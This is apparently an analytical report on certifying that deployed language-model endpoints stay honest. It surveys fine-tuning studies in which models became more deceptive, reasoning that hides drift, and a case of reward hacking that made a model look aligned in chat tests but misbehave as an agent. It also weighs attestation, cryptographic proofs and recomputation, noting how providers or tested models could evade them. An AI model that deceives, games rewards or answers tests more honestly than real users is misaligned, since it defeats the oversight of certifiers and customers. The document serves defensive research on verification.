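All of these defences weaken if the provider can tell the auditor from a customer. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. A certifier can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts at irregular times. This does not help when the provider routes questions by topic, as with Claude Fable 5.

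A provider with a valuable reputation may decide that serving a different model from the one tested isn't worth the risk of exposure. Repeated tests increase that risk. If the tests are independent, even a 20% chance of exposure each month becomes 74% over six months. The Maverick case suggests that exposure can be embarrassing, but Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name, and outsiders could test the released weights. The provider of a closed model could instead blame a failed retest on an ordinary update, and the certifier would struggle to prove otherwise. A certificate should lapse after a failed retest whatever the cause, so that the certifier doesn't have to prove intent. Holding the provider to one particular model would require a commitment to the weights themselves, for example through secure hardware.

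## Whether a small update can change honesty: experiments with induced drift

Suppose a monitor detects that an endpoint has changed, and the provider confirms that it updated the model to write better code. The certifier still doesn't know whether the new version lies more often. Researchers have studied this question by altering models and comparing their behaviour before and after.

### Narrow training with broad effects

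In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. As Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The effect therefore seems to depend on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as the flaws in the code.

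Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found patterns in the model's activations that they associate with a "misaligned persona", and strengthening or weakening these patterns made the model more or less misaligned. They also produced the effect with wrong information on other subjects, and with reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering.

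The size of the original effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Neither figure is a rate of lying, but later studies have measured lying.

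### Lying after fine-tuning

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on flawed code, maths or medical advice and tested it on parts of MASK. On questions that supply the relevant fact, the model's honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. For medical advice, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. Flawed code had its largest effect on requests for disinformation, where the score was 36.8 instead of 71.2. Wrong maths, however, did not reduce honesty on those requests.

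A provider is unlikely to train a model entirely on bad advice, but some could slip into a larger dataset. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% bad medical advice into ordinary training data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. Standard tests of ability would not have revealed the problem. Even with 20% bad advice, Llama scored 78.5% on school maths problems, compared with 77.4% after training on the ordinary data alone.

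The same team also trained Llama on simulated therapy conversations, using the ones the simulated users rated highest. Some of these users wanted the chatbot to endorse harmful ideas. On DeceptionBench, a test that compares a model's beliefs, reasoning and answers, the deception rate was 27.9% when no users wanted this, 30.5% when a tenth did, and 36.5% when all did. The published percentages imply fewer than 200 test scenarios, so the first increase is well within the noise, but the overall trend is more convincing.

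GPT-4o is closer to the models that a certifier would test. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on it, deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, the largest increase among their measures. The score on their broader alignment test rose by 13.4 points.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 harmful training sets. For deception they used 400 MASK questions, but they gave the judge the true fact and asked it to rate each answer. They report each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

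shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceives on 50% of questions before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The table gives averages over the 13 training sets.

| Model | Average shift, eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
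| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, but its shift in deception is larger than Qwen3-32B's. The models deceived on 46% to 70% of the questions before training, so a shift of 0.425 means an increase of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Betley's eight questions can miss such a change. Training on one set of wrong maths answers produced a score of zero on them, averaged over the eight models, but a deception shift of 0.31.

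### Changes that left honesty alone

The same studies also contain evidence that many changes do little harm. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift across behaviours was close to zero. The harm therefore came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Hu and colleagues also measured deception after harmless training. The original Llama had a deception rate of 26.9% on DeceptionBench. After training on correct code, maths or medical advice, the rate was 24.7%, 24.0% or 22.2% respectively. These figures give no sign that harmless training made the model more deceptive. But with so few scenarios, each difference is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so an increase of several points is still possible.

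Training a model on a narrow harmful task often fails to make it misaligned more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and only two became more misaligned both times than the same models trained on secure code. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before it became detectable, so stopping earlier would have avoided it with little loss in task performance. With GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions outsiders can't inspect, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance. A careful developer could probably avoid many of these side effects.

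Truthfulness was less robust than alignment in general. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell significantly in 13 runs, while scores on the alignment test fell significantly in seven. A model can fail TruthfulQA because it gets facts wrong, so some of these runs may have made the model less accurate without making it less honest.

Qwen3.8-27B is the best example of a model that stayed honest after harmful training, but the training method may explain why. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusted the attention calculations in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. A provider that retrained all the weights might get a different result.

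Harmless training can also raise an honesty score. In the study by Hu and colleagues, Llama trained on a mix containing 2% bad advice had a MASK score 10% below the original model's but about 40% below that of the model trained only on ordinary data. The ordinary data must therefore have raised the score by at least 30%.

Evidence on quantization is harder to interpret. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tested whether quantized models gave truthful answers about logic, common sense and popular misconceptions. Neutral prompts and prompts that encouraged honesty could improve the answers, while deceptive prompts could make them substantially worse. The paper also cites earlier work in which models kept their general performance even with one- or two-bit weights, but the mixed-data experiment showed that general performance is a poor guide to honesty. A certifier who learns that a provider has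 quantized a model should compare the original and quantized versions under pressure to deceive as well as on neutral questions.

### Measuring drift in known doses

Kaplan's October 2026 preprint is about how small a change in behaviour a tester can detect. He tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. His main experiments measured self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or powers it doesn't need), acceptance of human oversight, and compliance with harmful requests, but not honesty. He tested the first two traits with 30 questions each, in the six paraphrases described earlier, and the third with 35 questions that were not paraphrased. A language model classified each reply as aligned or not aligned.

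He fine-tuned each model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers to produce changes of known strength. He compared every version with one trained only on correct answers to the same questions. The difference between them, which he calls *drift*, therefore reflects the harmful content rather than fine-tuning in general.

In the null test, every version answered all the questions twice. On self-interest, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for two of the 40 versions, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

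Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time with that false-alarm rate. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. For Qwen with reasoning on, this was about 3 percentage points on self-interest, because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its results varied little. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. On the questions about harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

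These limits do not include every source of noise. The unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to 3 points between rented servers, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. An outside certifier can't choose which of a provider's servers will answer, so a similar difference between servers could look like an update.

### Drift in one trait and not another

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tried a broader set of questions covering seven traits. When he trained Qwen on harmful advice alone, its overall score fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). A tester who looked only at that score would have reported no change. But self-interested answers became much more common, lowering the aligned rate on that trait by about 18 points, and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16 points, though that result was borderline. If the other five traits had stayed the same, an equally weighted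 average across all seven traits would have fallen by only about 5 points.

He wrote new questions for these two traits, because traits chosen for their large effects tend to show smaller ones when retested. The drop in self-interest was 12 points the second time. Two of the other traits concerned honesty, such as whether the model invents references or admits mistakes. The preliminary run had only about 25 questions per trait, counting paraphrases, so it could have missed a moderate change in either.

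An honesty score can hide changes in the same way. MASK averages over several kinds of pressure, so a certifier should publish a result for each kind.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

In the main experiments, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until harmful examples made up 90% of the data. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models drifted steadily more as the harmful share grew.

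He also measured the models' internal activations, using published code that finds a direction associated with each trait and calculates how far each model has moved along it. The last two columns below give that movement as a percentage of the movement in the model trained only on harmful advice. The honesty column is the closest thing to a measure of honesty in his main experiments.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Internal reading, power-seeking | Internal reading, honesty |
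|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | 42% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | 66% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | 93% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | 100% |

At the 75% dose, a tester who left reasoning on could have stated with some confidence that self-interest had moved by less than 3 points, but with reasoning off it had moved by 30 points. Similarly, 2% of medical answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Llama, which never reasons, had drifted by 18.6 points at the same dose.

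The internal readings are sensitive, but they don't show that a change is harmful. Correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making the model's answers more self-interested. That shift was about twice the additional shift caused by harmful advice.

In a separate run at the 75% dose, only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, cutting the measured amount from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to remove some drift, though that result is less certain. Under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model does not appear to have planned something harmful and then covered it up. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another possible explanation for the effect is that reasoning gives the developer's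 original safety training more influence over the answer.

These results bear on the Claude Code change of March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. If honesty responds to reasoning the way self-interest does, shortening the reasoning should affect honesty much less than switching reasoning off. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied reasoning length and measured lying.

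### What an alarm or a steady score can mean

An alarm from a monitor is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a model can change a lot without any change in the trait a tester cares about. With reasoning on, Kaplan's Qwen model trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, which the original model almost never did. A monitor would probably have detected this, yet the model's self-interest score stayed within 4 points of the original. Other traits were less stable, and the Llama version's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points. Measuring the size of a change or the stability of another trait therefore can't replace a new honesty test.

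A steady honesty score is also weak evidence that the model is the same. Reasoning may keep a change from showing in the answers, and MASK may miss lies that do appear there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks one statement per scenario, while models often lie about something else in their reply. A second judge that read the whole conversation frequently found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. An update could therefore make the model lie more without changing its MASK score.

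Testing with reasoning both on and off would remove one of these blind spots, but some frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, can't be tested both ways. Customers can't switch between the two modes on these models either, so they can't trigger hidden drift by doing so. Where a provider lets customers reduce the amount of reasoning, as Anthropic does with Opus 5.5, the certifier should test the lowest setting as well as the default.

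### From small models to frontier updates

Kaplan studied two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters and did not test closed models or providers' updates. His 90% threshold comes from a few training runs with one model, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

Larger models are not necessarily safer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment increased with size, and the two models consistently affected by insecure code had 235 and 671 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion. The two results are compatible if size matters mainly above 70 billion parameters.

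The experiments differ more from real updates in how the model is trained. Most of them deliberately trained on bad answers and stopped there, whereas a provider would normally try to filter out such answers and would test the model before release. Further training can also undo the damage. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment by training on small amounts of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment. So a typical update probably changes honesty much less than these experiments did.

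An update could still cause drift by accident. In a 2025 study that Kaplan summarizes, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks, and it learned to cheat to earn its rewards, then became misaligned in unrelated ways. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Training on coding tasks is closer to a provider's normal training than a dataset of bad medical advice is, and the result suggests that a certificate based on chat questions may not hold for agents. The 2025 changes in GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 also show that updates to widely used models can alter behaviour substantially, although neither case included a measurement of lying.

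Kaplan thinks the most pressing open question is whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models as in his. In an earlier experiment he cites, James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice with reasoning off, and misaligned answers still appeared when they turned reasoning on. This answers the question only in part, because they used only entirely correct or entirely harmful data, and at 100% harmful data the drift was visible despite reasoning in Kaplan's smaller model too. Repeating his intermediate doses of harmful data on a large open-weight model, with MASK questions added, would show whether reasoning also hides drift in honesty.

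## Proving which model answered: secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A certificate could be tied to a model's weights instead of its name. The provider would publish a short fingerprint of the weights and configuration, the certifier would test the version with that fingerprint, and each later answer would come with evidence that the same version produced it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of part of such a system. One use Anthropic suggests is letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

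### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a number that a public function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct hundreds of gigabytes of weights from 256 bits either. An outsider can therefore compare hashes to check that two systems use the same weights, without seeing the weights.

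A system prompt is easier to guess. Someone with a thousand candidate prompts could hash them all and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. The result is a *commitment*, which hides the prompt but stops the provider from later claiming it was something else.

The provider can use a *Merkle tree* to prove something about one part of the weights. The provider splits the weight file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With a million blocks, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a particular block belongs to the file with the published root.

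A provider could publish the hash of one model and run another, so a published hash does not show which model answered a request. The certifier needs evidence linking the hash to the test answers, and the customer needs the same kind of evidence for later answers.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can provide this evidence through *attestation*, a signed report of what software they have loaded. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint that works this way:

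1. The server's main processor starts an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory, so the provider's other software can't read or alter it.
2. The processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up files as they load. A program in those files then checks the disk, which holds the software that runs the model.
3. The graphics processor (GPU) joins over an encrypted connection.
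4. The software hashes the weights and checks that they match the hash for the model's name.
5. The processor signs a report of the measurements. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the published software, and connects using a key created inside the virtual machine.

The provider has to publish the software that runs the model, or outsiders can't interpret the measurements. It can keep the weights private. Outsiders then can't calculate the correct hash of the weights themselves, but they can check that the model name always comes with the same hash. That is enough for a certificate, which only requires the served weights to match the tested ones.

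In tests of Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100, secure hardware cut throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second when the server handled one request at a time. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64. Providers serve many customers at once, so the 2.9% figure is probably more relevant to their costs.

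The H100 is less suitable for a frontier model, which needs many GPUs. It doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, so secure traffic between them has to pass through the main processor, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer would check a report on the virtual machine and another from the GPU. Both reports depend on signatures that trace back to the manufacturers.

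Customers therefore have to trust Intel or AMD, and Nvidia. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists risks including stolen manufacturer keys, faulty firmware and side channels (clues such as timing that leak secrets). The provider also has physical access to the machines. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with such access could extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. On AMD processors, they extracted secret keys from software running inside the virtual machine, but not the key that signs the reports. A provider with one of the Intel signing keys could sign a report for software it wasn't running. This is much harder to do unnoticed than changing a model name, but a certifier who suspects the provider can't treat attestation as conclusive.

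Song adds that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI processors. Anthropic serves Claude on both of these and on Nvidia's processors, so an attested certificate might cover only some of its endpoints.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that, for a language model, the proof establishes that some set of weights matches the published commitment and produces the given answer from the given prompt when run in the declared architecture.

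Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. The customer picks two random numbers, say (1, 10). Multiplying the second matrix by them gives (65, 87), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (239, 543). The claimed product must also give (239, 543) when multiplied by (1, 10), and it does. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. For large matrices, this check is far cheaper than the full multiplication. If all arithmetic is done modulo a prime of about two billion, a wrong product passes at most about once in two billion tries.

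Proof systems use more elaborate random checks to cover every step of the model's computation. They take the random numbers from a hash of the provider's messages, so the provider can't simply choose convenient numbers.

The historical baseline is zkLLM, published in 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that it proved each inference in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reran it on Llama 2 7B, where the 183 kB proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called such proofs infeasible for large models.

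FlashProve has since handled a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic figures cited by Infobae. That makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast, although the hardware may have differed. Its proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. One commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

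Even so, producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmark results as alpha.

FlashProve's proofs also cover less than a certifier would want. They handle at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Solberg explains that by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes, so a customer could receive a valid proof for an answer that is missing its final caveat.

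Sable, Solberg's own system, proves the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stops. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for about 6.4 cents, and it handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable currently suits only open-weight models.

### Proving a slightly different model

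FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of the model, because rounding in ordinary serving can vary from run to run, making an exact proof impractical. The integer version is close to the original but not identical. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the 16-bit original about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions in a test text. For FlashProve, the figure was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

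If the original and integer versions of a model disagree at 6.8% of positions, and the disagreements are independent, a 100-token answer has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one. A provider therefore can't serve the original model and prove its answers exactly with the integer version. It has to use the integer version both to answer users and to produce the proofs, and the certifier must test that version.

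Testing the original model would not be enough to replace testing its integer version. On 1,319 maths problems, Qwen3-32B began its answer in a step-by-step style 92 times, while its integer version did so 527 times. The integer version's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. As with GPT-4 in 2023, a change in how a model answers can affect its measured rate of lying even when its abilities barely change.

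Song's system avoids this problem by checking the calculations that the provider actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. The provider also commits to its hidden prompts and sampling rules. To save work, the proof covers only a random selection of steps. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks catch it is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

At the default threshold of 50%, 105 checks would miss the problem with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is small enough to deter a provider who can retry 2⁶⁴ times. Below the threshold, the system guarantees nothing, so a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass.

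This is reasonable for catching a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model, as Song intended. It is a poor fit for certifying honesty, because removing the word "not" can turn a true statement into a false one. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still wouldn't prevent that. The system is also at an early stage. It comes from one independent researcher, and its headline full-model proof, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

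### Checking by recomputation

Having someone else rerun the model takes much less computation, provided that they have the weights. But machines round differently even when they run the same model, so the checker can't require identical results.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method developed for open-weight models, deals with rounding errors by comparing only the largest activations, since the errors mostly affect values near zero. When the researchers recomputed the activations for 2,000 test queries, the 128 largest values in the model's last layer kept the same exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) 99.5% of the time. Across all 4,096 values, the share was 91.5%.

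The provider records these 128 values once for every 32 tokens and stores them as a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all of them. In a simplified example, the two largest values are 20 at position 5 and 28 at position 9. The line y = 10 + 2x passes through both, so the provider stores only the numbers 10 and 2. The checker reruns the model, finds its own largest values at positions 5 and 9, and compares them with the formula's values there. The real record takes 258 bytes, while storing all the activations would take 262 kB.

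The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. In tests on three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different GPUs. The true error rates are unlikely to be exactly zero. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing the error statistics from these experiments, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on new data.

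A rerun is faster than the original because the checker already has the finished answer and can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025), a later method, reports three to five times the throughput of the original generation. One version uses a shared random seed to work out which tokens the model should have picked. Another compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) from two output tokens, according to MATS, a research training programme.

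A customer can also check an answer without having the whole model. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the activations from a request, then reveals those along one path through the network and the weights that connect them. Checking takes the customer about 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights, which the provider of a closed model would want to keep secret.

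| Method | Cost | What a customer has to trust | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware (Cai and colleagues) | 3–15% less throughput | Chip makers and the physical security of the servers | Llama 3 8B |
| zkLLM | Under 15 minutes per proof | Cryptography | 13 billion parameters |
| FlashProve | 72–94 times the GPU time of serving | Cryptography and the checking software | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion |
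| Sable | 41–50 times the time of serving | Cryptography and the checking software | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | Cryptography and the rounding allowances | Qwen3-0.6B, for a full proof |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and a fast rerun | Whoever reruns the model | INTELLECT-1, 10 billion |

A provider could reduce the computation spent on cryptographic proofs by producing them only on request. If proving an answer takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, proving 1% of answers would add about 72% to the GPU time spent on serving. If a substitute model had written 10% of the answers, customers who challenged 30 answers at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers customers will challenge.

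### What customers of closed frontier models can check

FlashProve doesn't yet let anyone verify the weights behind Claude. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic tested it on a model with public weights and that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or other laboratories. In November 2026, Song still said that customers of closed models could not verify which model, precision or hidden prompt a provider had used.

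A simpler option would be for developers to sign their responses. Song dismisses this because the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That objection holds for a customer who suspects OpenAI or Anthropic, but a developer's signature would be very useful against the relays that resell their models. A relay that answered with GLM instead of GPT-6 Astra couldn't produce OpenAI's signature. The developer would also find it hard to disown a signed statement of the model and its hash if the statement later turned out to be false.

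The UK AI Security Institute has already tested a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 5, but that gave customers no way to link the checkpoint to the endpoint. An outside evaluator working inside Anthropic could check that link by hashing the released weights and rerunning a random sample of customer answers with a method like TOPLOC. The weights would never leave the company. Customers would have to trust the evaluator, who would need access to their conversations, which privacy rules might prevent. I think this is the most practical of these options for a frontier model today because it costs little and doesn't require special chips.

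### What a proof of identity leaves out

None of these methods measures honesty. Lying under pressure doesn't change a model's hash, and a model that recognises test questions and answers them more honestly than real ones will still have a valid proof for every answer. A proof also doesn't establish that the committed weights are any good. As its subtitle indicates, *Hollow-LLM Attack* concerns weights that take almost no computation to run. A certifier should therefore require proofs for its own test answers, so that the results come from the committed model and not from a better one the provider used for the test.

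Attestation covers the rest of the serving stack only if the provider includes it in what is measured. An attestation report describes the software loaded at launch. If that software later fetches its system prompt from a database, as a chatbot like Grok might, an employee could change the prompt without changing the report. The same applies to filters and to rules that route some requests elsewhere. The provider would have to put all of these in the measured files or have the measured software check their hashes.

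Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard would probably have been easier to detect with a cryptographic proof than with secure hardware. A customer checking a FlashProve-style proof against their own prompt would probably have noticed a hidden instruction, steering or extra weights, because the committed weights would not normally have produced the weakened answer from that prompt. With secure hardware, the original weights would still have had the right hash, so the customer would have learned of the safeguard only if someone had read the published software and found the code for it.

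A strict proof also flags harmless changes. For example, Anthropic's September 2025 fix to its method of choosing tokens would have changed the measured software and produced a new fingerprint, just as a new model would have.

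## How long a certificate can stay valid

A certifier who can't get attestation or a cryptographic proof has to estimate how long the tested system will stay unchanged. The best available data are the change rates that Chauvin and colleagues measured on 189 endpoints in the second half of 2025. They did not convert these rates into validity periods for certificates, so the periods below come from simple arithmetic on their figures.

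### The chance that nothing has changed

If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none within t years is

exp(−rt)

A certifier who wants to be 95% confident that the system is still the same can rely on a certificate for −ln(0.95)/r years. At the average rate of r = 0.86 changes a year, that is 0.0513/0.86 = 0.060 years, or 22 days.

| Endpoints | Changes a year | Confidence falls below 95% after | Confidence falls below 50% after |
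|---|---|---|---|
| All ten providers | 0.86 | 22 days | 10 months |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 days | 4 months |
| Azure, xAI and OpenAI together | 0.27 | 70 days | 2.6 years |
| OpenAI, highest plausible rate | 0.43 | 43 days | 19 months |

The last row is a cautious limit, because the monitor detected no changes at OpenAI and the true rate of change could be far lower. Justifying a one-year term in the same way would take about 58 endpoint-years of monitoring without a detected change, or three years with OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

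The formula assumes a constant rate, although providers probably make more changes around a product launch or a hardware upgrade. The measured rate also leaves out small changes, and it may not apply to today's most capable models. Even without these problems, 37 changes are too few for a precise estimate. They are consistent with average rates of about 0.6 to 1.2 changes a year, which give limits of 16 to 31 days.

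When endpoints differ widely, using their average rate of change distorts estimates for long periods more than for short ones. Suppose half of all endpoints never change and the other half change 1.72 times a year, so the average is still 0.86. After 22 days, 95% of endpoints would be unchanged, the same share the formula gives. After four years, half would be unchanged, but the formula gives 3%. A certifier can therefore use the average to set a term of a few weeks, but needs the endpoint's own record to set a term of several years.

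### The same system and an honest system

A customer doesn't need the system to stay the same, only to stay as honest as the certificate claims. If a fraction f of changes pushes the rate of dishonest answers above the certified bound, those changes arrive at a rate of fr, and the chance of none by time t is exp(−frt). At 0.86 changes a year, the 95% limit then depends on f:

| Share of changes that break the bound | 95% limit |
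|---|---|
| All | 22 days |
| Half | 44 days |
| A quarter | 87 days |
| One in ten | 7 months |
| One in 100 | 6 years |

A certifier could issue a one-year certificate with 95% confidence if no more than about 6% of changes broke the bound. The true fraction, f, may well be that low, since many changes affect only hardware or software, but there is no good estimate of it. The fine-tuning experiments show that training can make a model less honest, but they don't measure how often providers' updates do so. Kaplan lists several studies that followed deployed models over time, including one that traced moral values across successive versions of 14 models. None of them reports the smallest change it could have detected.

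The share also depends on how much room there is below the bound. In a 2025 study that Kaplan cites, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. If these had been lies, the rate would have grown almost tenfold without exceeding a bound of 1%. When Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format, the rate doubled, which would have put it above the bound. So f depends on the certified bound and on the questions, and isn't a fixed property of a provider.

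Researchers could estimate f by retesting endpoints after detected changes. If they compared honesty before and after 50 changes and none had broken the bound, the 3/n shortcut would put f at no more than 6%, just low enough for a one-year term. But with a 5% false-alarm rate split evenly between rises and falls, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 50 harmless changes would look like a rise, so the researchers would have to run a second test on every apparent rise. They would also need a test result from before each change.

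The certificate may also have been wrong on the day of issue. A test with 95% confidence allows a 5% chance of that, and a 22-day term adds another 5%, so the customer can have only 90% confidence on the last day. To keep 95% overall, the certifier could allow 2.5% for each risk. The test would then need about 370 answers without a lie instead of 300, and the term would shrink to 11 days.

### When to end a certificate

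The simplest rule is an expiry date. Customers can check it without any equipment, and nobody has to decide whether a change has happened. But a long validity period leaves customers relying on a certificate for a system they no longer use. The table is based on the assumptions that the system changes 0.86 times a year and that the provider never restores the old version.

| Term | Chance of no change by the end | Average share of the term after a change |
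|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 93% | 3% |
| 90 days | 81% | 10% |
| 1 year | 42% | 33% |
| 4 years | 3% | 72% |

Another rule is to end the certificate when the provider announces a change. The certifier has to do almost nothing, and the rule would have worked for DeepSeek's update in October 2026. It wouldn't have worked for Nebius, which keeps the details of its changes private, or for Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, which the company hadn't yet noticed. A contract that requires notice would solve only the problem with Nebius.

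A certifier with a monitor can end the certificate when the monitor detects a change. If alarms came 0.86 times a year, a certificate that ended only after an alarm would last 14 months on average, far longer than 22 days. An alarm can have a harmless cause, so it makes sense to suspend the certificate, repeat the honesty test and reinstate the certificate if the system passes.

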